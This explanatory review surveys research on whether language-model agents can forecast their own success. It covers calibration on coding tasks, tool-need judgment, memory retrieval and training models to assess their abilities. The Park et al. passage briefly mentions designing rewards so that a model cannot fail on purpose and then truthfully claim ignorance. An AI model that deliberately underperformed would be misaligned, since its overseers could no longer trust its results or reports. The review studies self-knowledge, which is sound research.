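Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python tasks and asked them for the percentage chance that they would solve each one. The prompt told the models to reply with only the percentage and not to solve the task, and it warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The models wrote the code separately. The researchers turned reasoning off because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its reasoning before making its prediction.

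Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and the ability to tell these tasks apart seemed to improve too. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend.

The newest models in that experiment, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025. In *Blind Spots* (2026), somewhat newer models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chances of success before taking any action. They all overestimated their chances, by amounts ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell by 2 to 3 points more than their forecasts did.

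### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's forecasts to improve as it learned more about its task. They tested this with ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 of the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, the agent estimated its chance of fixing the bug within its limit of 70 calls. The experimenters told the agent in the prompt that they would judge the accuracy of its estimates, not whether it fixed the bug.

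All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. By the end, just four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better than after their first tool call at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the tasks they would fail. The Sonnet models first got better at this and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, and the difference shrank. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the others, and some did worse.

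Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which the average fix changes 107 lines in four files. As in the engineer's example, a second agent built on the same model made the forecast. It read the working agent's record after a quarter, half and three-quarters of the steps. Other agents made forecasts before or after the work. Each cell of the table gives the average estimate, followed by the AUROC.

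| When the forecast was made | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
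| After the work, when asked to find faults | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

Here confidence fell during the work, but for GPT and Claude it fell almost equally on successful and unsuccessful attempts, so the drop did not indicate whether an attempt would succeed. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by 38 on those that failed.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer prompted to look for signs of confusion. The tasks and models also differed. Neither study shows that an agent halfway through a task has a much better idea of how it will end. *Last Step Matters* (2026), which tested uncertainty signals in agents doing online research, also found that early uncertainty could not predict failure.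 These agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubts about the first might have had little to do with the final answer.

### Judging a finished patch

In the Kaddour study, the models overestimated their success even after finishing the work, although a finished patch should be easier to judge than a plan because the reviewer can read the code. The average estimate after the work was 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, but the models had solved only 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks. The estimates for the engineer's bug followed this pattern, rising from 72% before the work to 78% during it and 92% once the patch was complete. The estimate was still 85% when a reviewer looked for faults. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

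Forecasts made before the work tended to discriminate between successes and failures better than reviews of the finished patch, even though the forecaster had less information. This was true of all three models, but with only 100 tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for discrimination was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

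Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, a forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting and had nowhere to look it up. A reviewer who saw the patch, which had sensible-looking logic, put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. The forecaster had identified a fact that the agent might not have stored, which is the kind of gap that self-knowledge ought to reveal.

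Asking the reviewer to find faults in a patch, rather than judge whether it was correct, reduced overconfidence in all three models. For example, one failed patch added a field to a list of data that a library catalogue fetches. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer looking for faults noticed that a later function would leave the field out of the output, and gave it 25%. Fault-finding reviews took about 23 steps and cost $0.52 each, compared with 13 steps and $0.23 for ordinary ones.

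The new prompt could have helped by making the reviewer more pessimistic about all patches or about bad patches in particular. GPT became more pessimistic about all patches, lowering its estimates by 11 points for successful ones and 12 for failed ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16, so these models may have found real faults. But with so few successful patches, even these differences could be due to chance.

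If a prompt only makes a model more pessimistic, a simple formula can do the same job for less money. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which converts each original estimate s into:

rescaled estimate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + b)))

The values of a and b come from comparing past estimates with their outcomes. For GPT, rescaling the ordinary reviews reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while asking for faults reduced it only to 0.30. Rescaling leaves the AUROC at 0.58 as long as a is positive. Because the estimates barely distinguish successes from failures, the rescaled ones are probably all fairly close to 35%. An error of 0.01 would be hard to repeat on new tasks, since a success rate of 35% measured on 100 patches has a standard error of about 5 points.

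### Longer tasks and newer models

The strongest models of late 2026 also overestimate their finished work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4, on 26 engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The models had 4 to 18 hours per task. They could usually test their work on some example cases, but their scores depended on hidden ones. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 was an estimate of the best achievable result.

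After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the hidden score. All 14 models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. Beam 1.0, one of the weakest models, had the smallest error, at 13 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had the largest, at 40. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time. The true score fell within the range in 55% of runs and below it in 44%.

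Much of this error came from assuming that success on the example cases would carry over to new ones. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, but the models expected a drop of only 5.5. On one task, agents had to detect faults in machine bearings from vibration data. Every solution scored perfectly on the example machines, but most failed badly on new ones. In half of all runs, the agent mentioned that its work might not generalise, but the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

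The choice of tasks may explain some of the optimism. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading model did too well in trials, so a model that judged ordinary engineering tasks accurately could still overestimate its scores on the tasks they kept. But this can't explain all of it, because on 14 tasks where the models closely predicted their scores on the example cases, they expected to score 7 points lower on the hidden cases but scored 20 points lower.

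The models were better at comparing their own attempts. Using a model's forecasts to choose among eight attempts would have achieved 41% of the improvement possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 50% for choosing by scores on the example cases.

These results cover only estimates of success made after the work. The findings on whether confidence rises or falls during a repair, and on whether advance forecasts distinguish successes from failures better than later reviews do, come from models released by early 2026. There appear to be no published experiments in which the strongest models of late 2026 forecast their success before starting.

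### How overconfidence can disappear without self-knowledge

Newer models will probably look less overconfident on the older tests, but this would not by itself show that they know themselves better. Suppose an overconfident agent always gives 77% as its chance of success, Gemini's average after the work. If its developers improve its coding without changing its forecasts, the gap between those forecasts and its actual success rate will shrink.

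| Share of tasks the agent solves | Forecast for every task | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 77% | 55 points | 0.5 |
| 50% | 77% | 27 points | 0.5 |
| 77% | 77% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 77% | −13 points | 0.5 |

When the agent solves 77% of its tasks, its constant prediction of 77% is perfectly calibrated, although the agent has learned nothing about itself. It would give the engineer the same 77% chance of success for a spelling mistake and for the authentication bug. If she moved on to harder work and its success rate fell back to 50%, it would again be overconfident by 27 points.

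Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern in the Kaddour study. Its average estimate was 10 points too high halfway through the work and 10 points too low three-quarters of the way through, so it was presumably about right at some point in between. But its AUROC was 0.52 both times, which means its estimates were barely better than chance at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail.

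A fairer test would use tasks of varying difficulty and check whether a model's predicted success falls as much as its actual success on harder tasks, as *Blind Spots* did with its two sets of tasks. Even then, the model's forecasts would have to be more accurate than an outsider's to show self-knowledge.

### Judging whether a task needs a tool

An agent also has to decide whether it can rely on what it has stored or should use a tool. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested this with 1,076 tasks and 18 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4. In 310 tasks every part required a tool, for instance to get today's weather. Another 398, such as translations, required none, and the remaining 368 mixed the two. Each model first listed the tools it would need without using them. Separately, it carried out the task and was free to use tools or not. The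 score for each was the overlap between the model's set of tools, X, and the correct set, T:

J = (number of tools in both X and T) / (number of tools in either)

If a task requires only a weather tool and the model lists a weather tool and a search engine, it scores 1/2. If the task requires no tools, the model scores 1 if it lists none and 0 if it lists any.

On tasks that required tools throughout, every model averaged about 97% or more when listing them. That sounds like excellent self-knowledge, but a model that asked for every available tool would also do well on these tasks. The tasks that required no tools were much more revealing:

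| Model | Said no tool was needed | Used no tool | Said none was needed but used one | Completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 46% | 10% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 45% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% | 22% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 42% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 17% | 25% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 correctly judged that it needed no tool on 68% of these tasks, but used one anyway on most of those. GPT-4o often claimed to need a tool and then managed without one. A model's stated need for a tool therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will use one.

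Li and colleagues count any tool use on these tasks as an error, but the last column casts doubt on this. The three models that used tools most often also completed the most tasks correctly, according to the model that marked them. The tools may have helped, or the marking model may have scored answers higher for using them. The correct sets of tools were also the same for all 18 models, because they were based on general rules about what language models lack, such as live data. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model knows what language models can usually do, more than whether it knows its own abilities.

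*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a test that does depend on the agent's own ability. Agents could answer a set of astronomy questions with their own underlying model or hand them to a specialist model that was actually worse. They rarely used their own model. They may have assumed that a specialist must be better, or they may never have tested how well they could do alone. Agents in the study also overestimated their own scores on average, and more reasoning made almost no difference.

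### Confidence that models do not act on

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found a similar gap between confidence and effort. They tested nine models on questions and coding problems. Each model estimated its chance of success before solving a problem, with instructions not to start working on it, and rated its answer afterwards. Both numbers tended to be higher for problems the model got right. But how long the models reasoned was not consistently related to their confidence.

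Models varied in how well they predicted their own success. The predictions Gemini 3 Flash made before solving 100 test problems had an AUROC of 0.82, but their expected calibration error was 0.47. Gemma 4 had an AUROC of only 0.53. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to meet the study's standards for both discrimination and calibration, before and after answering.

Cao and colleagues then built a program that acts on Sonnet's confidence. After each answer, a small classifier uses the two numbers to decide whether the model should stop or try again, with a limit of four attempts in total. If the model has produced several answers, it picks one without seeing the confidence scores. Across 1,859 questions, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78.

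When Sonnet reasoned longer, its accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the problems where it was least confident in its first answer, and fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on those where it was most confident. Reasoning longer about doubtful problems isn't always sensible, however, because it doesn't help with a problem the model will never solve.

It is less clear that the improvement came from the confidence signal. In a smaller test on 100 questions, a single attempt scored 44.0% and the full program scored 47.0%. A version that made the same number of attempts but chose at random when to retry scored 45.7%, so more than half of the gain may have come from trying again. The test was far too small to settle the matter, since the confidence interval for the full program ran from 37% to 57%.

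Sonnet's confidence was also of little use for choosing between answers to the same problem, though it gave some indication of which problems were hard for the model. The typical spread in confidence was 0.048 across attempts at one problem, compared with 0.270 across different problems.

Models act on their confidence in some situations. When Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts for coding tasks, the models quite consistently accepted those for which their stated confidence was above a certain threshold. But each model had to write its estimate immediately before its decision, so the number was already in its context. Cao and colleagues looked at how long models reasoned, without asking the models to base this on their confidence. Both results could be true if models use confidence mainly when a prompt makes them state it before deciding.

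### Self-forecasts and outside forecasts

An engineer could also ask a different model for the forecast. Kaddour and colleagues tried this with 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Only GPT seemed to favour its own work, but both models were overconfident about both sets of patches. On GPT's patches, both reviewers had an AUROC of 0.55. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5.5 were no more optimistic about their own research ideas than other models were. Overconfidence therefore doesn't seem to be mainly a preference for one's own work, and an outside model may share it. In their advance forecasts, GPT, Gemini and Claude all predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

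Studies of simpler predictions mostly find that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, a model trained on the results of many models predicted correctness better than models trained only on their own results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted their own behaviour from their own records no better than they predicted other models' behaviour from those models' records. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models explaining their own behaviour. The main exception is *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), in which models estimated the probabilities of their own outputs better than other models could, although this tests whether a model can predict what it will write rather than whether it will succeed.

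An engineer can also forecast success by measuring how difficult the task is. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared two agent programs, both running Qwen3.5 models, on 7,102 software tasks. One solved 47% and the other 33%, but the same tasks tended to be hard for both, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.67. Repeated attempts at one task also usually had the same outcome. An engineer who knew how another agent had done on a task could therefore make a good forecast without asking the agent to predict its own success.

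She rarely has that information about a new bug, and simpler measures of difficulty are weaker predictors. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) found that fixed features of a task can predict success, but some of those features describe the correct patch, which nobody has before the work is done. Patch size is also not a very good guide. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), its correlation with success was only −0.38, and there were 12 tasks that no agent solved even though each required at most ten changes to a single file. The same study found that an agent's model was a better predictor of which tasks it would solve than the program around the model. Models therefore differ in ways that a general measure of difficulty would miss, and a model's knowledge of itself could in principle capture those differences.

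There is little evidence so far that models' predictions reflect knowledge of their own abilities in particular. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that self-assessments were better at separating successes from failures in subjects where task difficulty varied more, as one would expect if models mainly recognise hard tasks. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three recent models to predict how long they would take on each of 222 tasks. The median forecast was 15 minutes for every model, but the median time taken was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The forecasts did not reflect that Sol was about twice as fast as Fable.

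While an agent is working, the length of its run so far can predict success better than its confidence does. Hathidara studied a small, older Qwen2.5 model in household simulations, text games and online shopping. Before any special training, the model's confidence had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86. The step number is predictive because long runs tend to fail, so it can't help predict success before the first step.

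To test whether an agent knows anything about its chances that an outsider does not, an experiment would need to compare forecasts from the agent, a different model and a measure of difficulty. All three forecasts would be based on the same task descriptions and scored against the same outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues came closest to this, but they compared reviewers of finished patches, and 25 tasks are too few to answer the question.

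## Whether track records and training improve self-assessment

In most of these experiments, agents had to forecast their success without knowing how their earlier attempts had turned out. To supply that information, an engineer can put a record of past attempts in the agent's context, where the agent can reason about it, or developers can train the model on its own successes and failures, which changes its weights but doesn't give the agent a record to read.

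### Memory stores that an agent can read

Many agents keep their records in a database outside the model, which serves much the same purpose as the episodic memory in the 2025 proposal. The agent or its user can read these entries, unlike the model's weights, and can count them and delete the wrong ones. But a long record won't fit in the context, so a program has to choose which entries to retrieve.

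*Generative Agents* (2023) introduced an influential way to choose. Its agents were characters in a simulated village, and each had a "memory stream", a list of its observations and actions in plain sentences. The program gave every entry a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last retrieved the entry, so it halves in about six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program creates the entry, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking someone on a date. Relevance measures how similar the entry's text is to a description of the current situation. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and copies the highest-scoring entries into the context. From time to time, the model also draws conclusions from recent entries, such as that a character is dedicated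 to his research. It stores each conclusion with a list of the entries that support it, so an agent can check the evidence for what it believes about itself.

Most retrieval-based memories still use this score, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of how people travel around a city, combines similar terms. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the score for coding agents. It gives relevance a weight of 3, importance 2 and recency 0.5, and measures time in the agent's steps instead of hours.

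None of these terms depends directly on whether an attempt succeeded, so the retrieved entries may not be a fair sample of the agent's results. Suppose an agent has logged ten attempts to repair login code, of which three succeeded, and the model rated the failures as more important. If the context has room for five entries, all five could be failures, and the agent might conclude that it never succeeds. To estimate its success rate, it needs to count the successes and failures across all ten attempts.

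A memory's relevance can also be a poor guide to whether it will help. *MemCredit* (2026) measured how much individual memories improved the decisions of agents working on websites, and found essentially no overall association between a memory's relevance and the improvement. Memories were about six times as useful after a failure as at other times.

### How ten attempts should change a forecast

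Suppose the agent gives a login repair a 75% chance of success, and then finds the ten similar repairs in its record, three of them successful. How far the forecast should fall depends on how much evidence the original 75% represents. One reasonable choice is to treat it as equal to three successes in four attempts. (In statistical terms, the prior is a Beta(3, 1) distribution.) Adding the real attempts to the imaginary ones gives:

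new forecast = (3 + 3) / (4 + 10) = 6/14, or about 43%

A forecaster with better reason to trust the original estimate would give it more weight:

| Weight of the original 75% | Forecast after 3 successes in 10 |
|---|---|
| 4 attempts | 43% |
| 10 attempts | 53% |
| 40 attempts | 66% |

Since agents' unaided forecasts have mostly been overconfident and only weakly related to success, giving them a low weight seems sensible. Ten attempts still leave a lot of uncertainty. With a weight of 4, there is a 90% chance that the true success rate is between about 22% and 65%.

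*When to Forget* (2026) proposes a simpler calculation for deciding which memories to keep. Each memory's score is the success rate of the tasks for which the agent retrieved it, with more weight for tasks that the memory influenced more. A memory with no results gets 50%. If all ten repairs counted equally, a memory retrieved for every repair would score 30%. But a memory with one success and no failures would score 100%, whereas one success would raise the forecast in the example only from 75% to 80%.

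The new forecast of 43% applies equally to every login repair, so it may correct the agent's overconfidence without helping it choose between repairs. To choose between them, the agent would have to divide its record by type of repair. If five repairs involved password forms and five involved expired sessions, and all three successes were on password forms, the same prior would give forecasts of 67% for password forms and 33% for expired sessions. These separate forecasts are more useful if the difference is real. But if the two types were equally hard, all three successes would still fall into one group by chance about one time in six.

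### Learning from contracts won and lost

Barkan and colleagues also used their $1 coding contracts to test whether models can learn from their own track record. Each model received 512 sequences of nine contracts. Its earlier decisions, code, results and total profit stayed in its context, and the prompt included an instruction to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

The tasks came from two sets: 271 that all the models originally tested had solved, and 193 that they had all failed. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so whatever had happened so far, the next task was equally likely to be either. (For two models released later, the researchers replaced the tasks that didn't fit.)

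Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience. By the fifth contract it accepted about half, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or acceptance rate and continued to earn roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, with only slight gains in AUROC. Several smaller models became worse at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

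A model can earn more without ranking tasks any better. The imaginary Agent A from the first section made $2 by accepting every contract it rated above 50%. With the same estimates, it would have made $3 by accepting only those above 70%, since it would have taken five contracts and solved four.

The models' acceptance rates fell more than their stated confidence did. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, since a cautious model accepts a contract only when its confidence is well above 50%, and a small drop in confidence can make it decline many more contracts. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50% through the ninth contract, but this alone doesn't show that the models failed to learn. Someone who started at 75%, with the prior from the login example, and then saw four successes and four failures should still expect to succeed 58% of the time.

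Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about self-knowledge. A model saw results only for contracts it accepted, so a model that declined too many got no feedback on that mistake. And because the models had either all solved or all failed each task, a model could have chosen perfectly just by judging how hard the tasks were in general.

### Summaries of past results

A summary takes up less of the context than a full record. In *Credence Calibration Game?* (Fang, Zhao and Cheng, 2025), four open models played a game in which they answered questions, stated their confidence and won or lost points. Each model then received new questions along with a summary of its accuracy, average confidence, score and whether it had been overconfident.

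The table shows results on difficult chemistry and computer science exam questions, from the version of the game with heavier penalties for confident mistakes. Calibration error here means expected calibration error.

| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 30% → 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 → 0.53 | 0.52 → 0.59 | 39% → 36% |
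| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.56 → 0.57 | 31% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 → 0.41 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 45% → 41% |

The summary improved calibration in every case, but the models remained badly calibrated. AUROC rose by 0.06 or 0.07 for the two larger models and hardly at all for the smaller ones. All four also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, although Llama 3.1 70B lost no accuracy on trivia questions, where its calibration error halved.

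In the other version of the game, a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one earned, and the points at stake rose with confidence, which rewards exaggeration. A player with a 70% chance of being right would expect to win about 20 points by saying 70% and about 40 by saying 99%. Yet this version improved calibration almost as much, so the improvement probably came more from telling the models they were overconfident than from the models working out how to maximise their points.

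In a later version of the paper, Fang and colleagues combined the summary with an instruction to reason before answering. On trivia questions, the summary alone reduced Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 0.20 to 0.17, and reasoning alone raised its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.73. Ten rounds of the game were often as useful as fifty, which makes sense if the main lesson is about general overconfidence. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was already fairly well calibrated, gained little.

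### Records built from unreliable feedback

Barkan's models learned the true result of every contract they accepted, but in ordinary use an agent may learn only that a user seemed satisfied. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could work out their own strengths from such feedback. Each model answered exam questions from 20 subjects in 50 sessions of 50 questions. A simulated user responded to every answer. The user's feedback was reliable in the three subjects where it was an expert, but in the others it might accept a wrong answer or express uncertainty.

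The models then estimated their accuracy in each subject. Their score was 1 minus the average error, so estimates that were off by 20 percentage points on average would score 0.80. The table compares these estimates with three alternatives for five of the models:

| Model | Actual accuracy | 50% for every subject | Model's estimates without a history | Model's estimates after reading its history | Average feedback, used for every subject |
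|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

For 15 of the 18 models, the estimates were less accurate after the model read its history than without one. The models were not always overconfident; without a history, DeepSeek V4 Pro underestimated its accuracy by 68 points.

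When Yin and colleagues gave 18 models the correct percentages from their track records, all 18 repeated them exactly. The difficulty was in calculating those percentages from a list of comments. Even with correct feedback on every answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.84, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.99. An agent would therefore do better to have an ordinary program do the counting.

Counting doesn't make up for scarce or faulty evidence, however. Sessions averaged only two or three questions per subject, and some of those questions got no clear feedback. For 14 of the 18 models, using the overall average for every subject was more accurate than any of four methods that made a separate estimate for each. Pooling all 50 sessions greatly raised the average score for simple counting, to 0.85. Missing feedback did more harm than wrong feedback, since correcting the wrong feedback would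 have raised the score only to 0.89, while filling in the missing feedback as well would have raised it to 1.

An accurate summary of past results also may not predict future ones. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues used results on four questions per subject to predict results on the next four. Using a separate success rate for each subject gave better predictions than using one overall rate in only two of six set-ups. Four questions per subject is a very small sample, so this doesn't show that the models lacked real strengths and weaknesses.

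### Training a model to judge what it can solve

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger model. They had each model try every problem five times to measure what it could solve. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

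The table compares the results of two kinds of training in mathematics. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the correct decision, with or without an explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning and decision, and gets a reward of +1 if the decision is correct and −1 if it isn't. The judgment score (macro F1) averages how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and how well it identifies those it can't, and a perfect score is 1. "Ability kept" is the model's problem-solving performance after training as a percentage of its performance before.

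| Model | Judgment before | Judgment after supervised training on decisions alone | Ability kept | Judgment after reinforcement learning | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 11% | 0.80 | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 13% | 0.80 | 101% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 89% | 0.77 | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 84% | 0.75 | 101% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2% | 0.89 | 102% |
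| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 3% | 0.89 | 101% |

A model uses the same weights to judge a problem and to solve it, so training its judgment can damage the ability being judged. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems and learns to identify exactly those 60. If the training leaves it able to solve only 20 of them, its judgments still match the original results perfectly, but it is now wrong about 40 problems. Yang and colleagues therefore retested every model's abilities after training. Fu and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which a model gains knowledge but its self-judgment does not adjust to match.

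Supervised training did less damage when it included explanations. Gentler methods, such as training a small set of added weights or mixing in ordinary problems, preserved nearly all of the models' ability in some cases. But these methods still produced lower judgment scores on mathematics than reinforcement learning did. On science questions, reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage, and the 14-billion-weight Qwen model scored higher after supervised training with explanations.

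The judgment transferred to some new tasks. Training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics raised its score on Python problems from 0.36 to 0.64, and training Qwen3-4B on science raised its score from 0.41 to 0.63, with no loss of coding ability. On a new set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest. Its judgment transferred less well from mathematics to science, where it scored 0.51.

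A model could do all this by learning which problems are hard for language models in general. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured how often an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each Python problem. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, a trained model's decisions still correlated with its own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. When they controlled for the trained model's own success rate instead, its decisions correlated with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09. The trained models had therefore learned something more specific than what is hard for OLMoE. An outside model trained on the same successes and failures might have learned it too, so the result doesn't establish privileged access.

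When a much larger model answered the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B had classified as too hard, accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. Sending the larger model the same number of problems at random raised accuracy to only 72%. But a problem with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 67% chance of at least one success in five, so an engineer who will accept only one attempt would need a stricter definition of "solvable".

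### Training a model to know what it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained a model with an evolutionary method. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, and asked each copy trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers. If a copy said it knew an answer, it earned 2 points for getting the question right and nothing for getting it wrong. It earned 1 point whenever it said it didn't know. The higher score for correct answers discouraged copies from failing on purpose and then truthfully claiming ignorance. The next version of the model combined the random changes, with those from higher-scoring copies counting more, and the process repeated.

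They measured discrimination with d′, which compares how often a model says "yes" to questions it gets right and to questions it gets wrong:

d′ = z(share of "yes" among right answers) − z(share of "yes" among wrong answers)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance on a normal curve, so a model scores 0 if it says "yes" equally often to questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B said "yes" to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.29. After training, the figures were about 71% and 31%, for a d′ of 1.02. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to about 0.75, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 51%. Four other models made similar gains in d′, and only one lost accuracy, by one percentage point.

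The trained 3B model's d′ was slightly higher than the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training. But a "yes" from Sonnet was more reliable. Sonnet was wrong on only 4% of the questions it said it knew, compared with 30% for the 3B model, because Sonnet knew far more of the answers.

The training also affected the model's answers to a prompt not used in training, which told it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. With this prompt, the 3B model appropriately answered or declined 78% of questions, up from 60%.

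Self-judgment training transferred only partly to new knowledge. Park and colleagues taught a 1.5B model facts about fictional events and then trained its self-judgment on ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model was consulting its own knowledge. But the accuracy of its yes/no judgments fell from 54% to 49%, although it could answer 51% of the questions. Its few "yes" answers carried some information, but if every judgment was a clear yes or no, these figures imply that it said "yes" to fewer than 3% of the questions it got right.

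Both studies used fairly small models and short problems. Park and colleagues expect that judging whether one knows a fact will differ from judging whether one can complete a task with many steps. Liu and colleagues leave open how far feedback and training can improve models' metacognition, and whether any improvement is general or specific to a task.

### When a record misleads

A record describes a particular agent working under particular conditions. If the developers replace the underlying model, the old results belong to a different agent, though they may still indicate which tasks are hard. A forecast can include the old attempts but give each one less weight. If each of the ten login repairs counts as a fifth of an attempt, the forecast becomes (3 + 0.6)/(4 + 2), or 60%, instead of 43%. How much to discount the old attempts is a matter of judgment until the new model has its own results.

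New tools can make an agent's track record obsolete even if the model stays the same. An agent that failed seven repairs because it could not run the tests may succeed at similar ones once it can. A record of outcomes alone can't show this, so records should also include the tools, the limits and the reason for each failure. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may also apply an old strategy when its conditions no longer hold.

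When a task is unfamiliar, a memory store that compares texts may retrieve the wrong precedents. It might match a new login bug with old ones because they share the words "authentication" and "token", even if only the new bug depends on the timing between two servers. The agent would then have a precise success rate for the wrong kind of task. If no past task in the record is really similar, the agent should fall back on its overall success rate and treat the forecast as uncertain.

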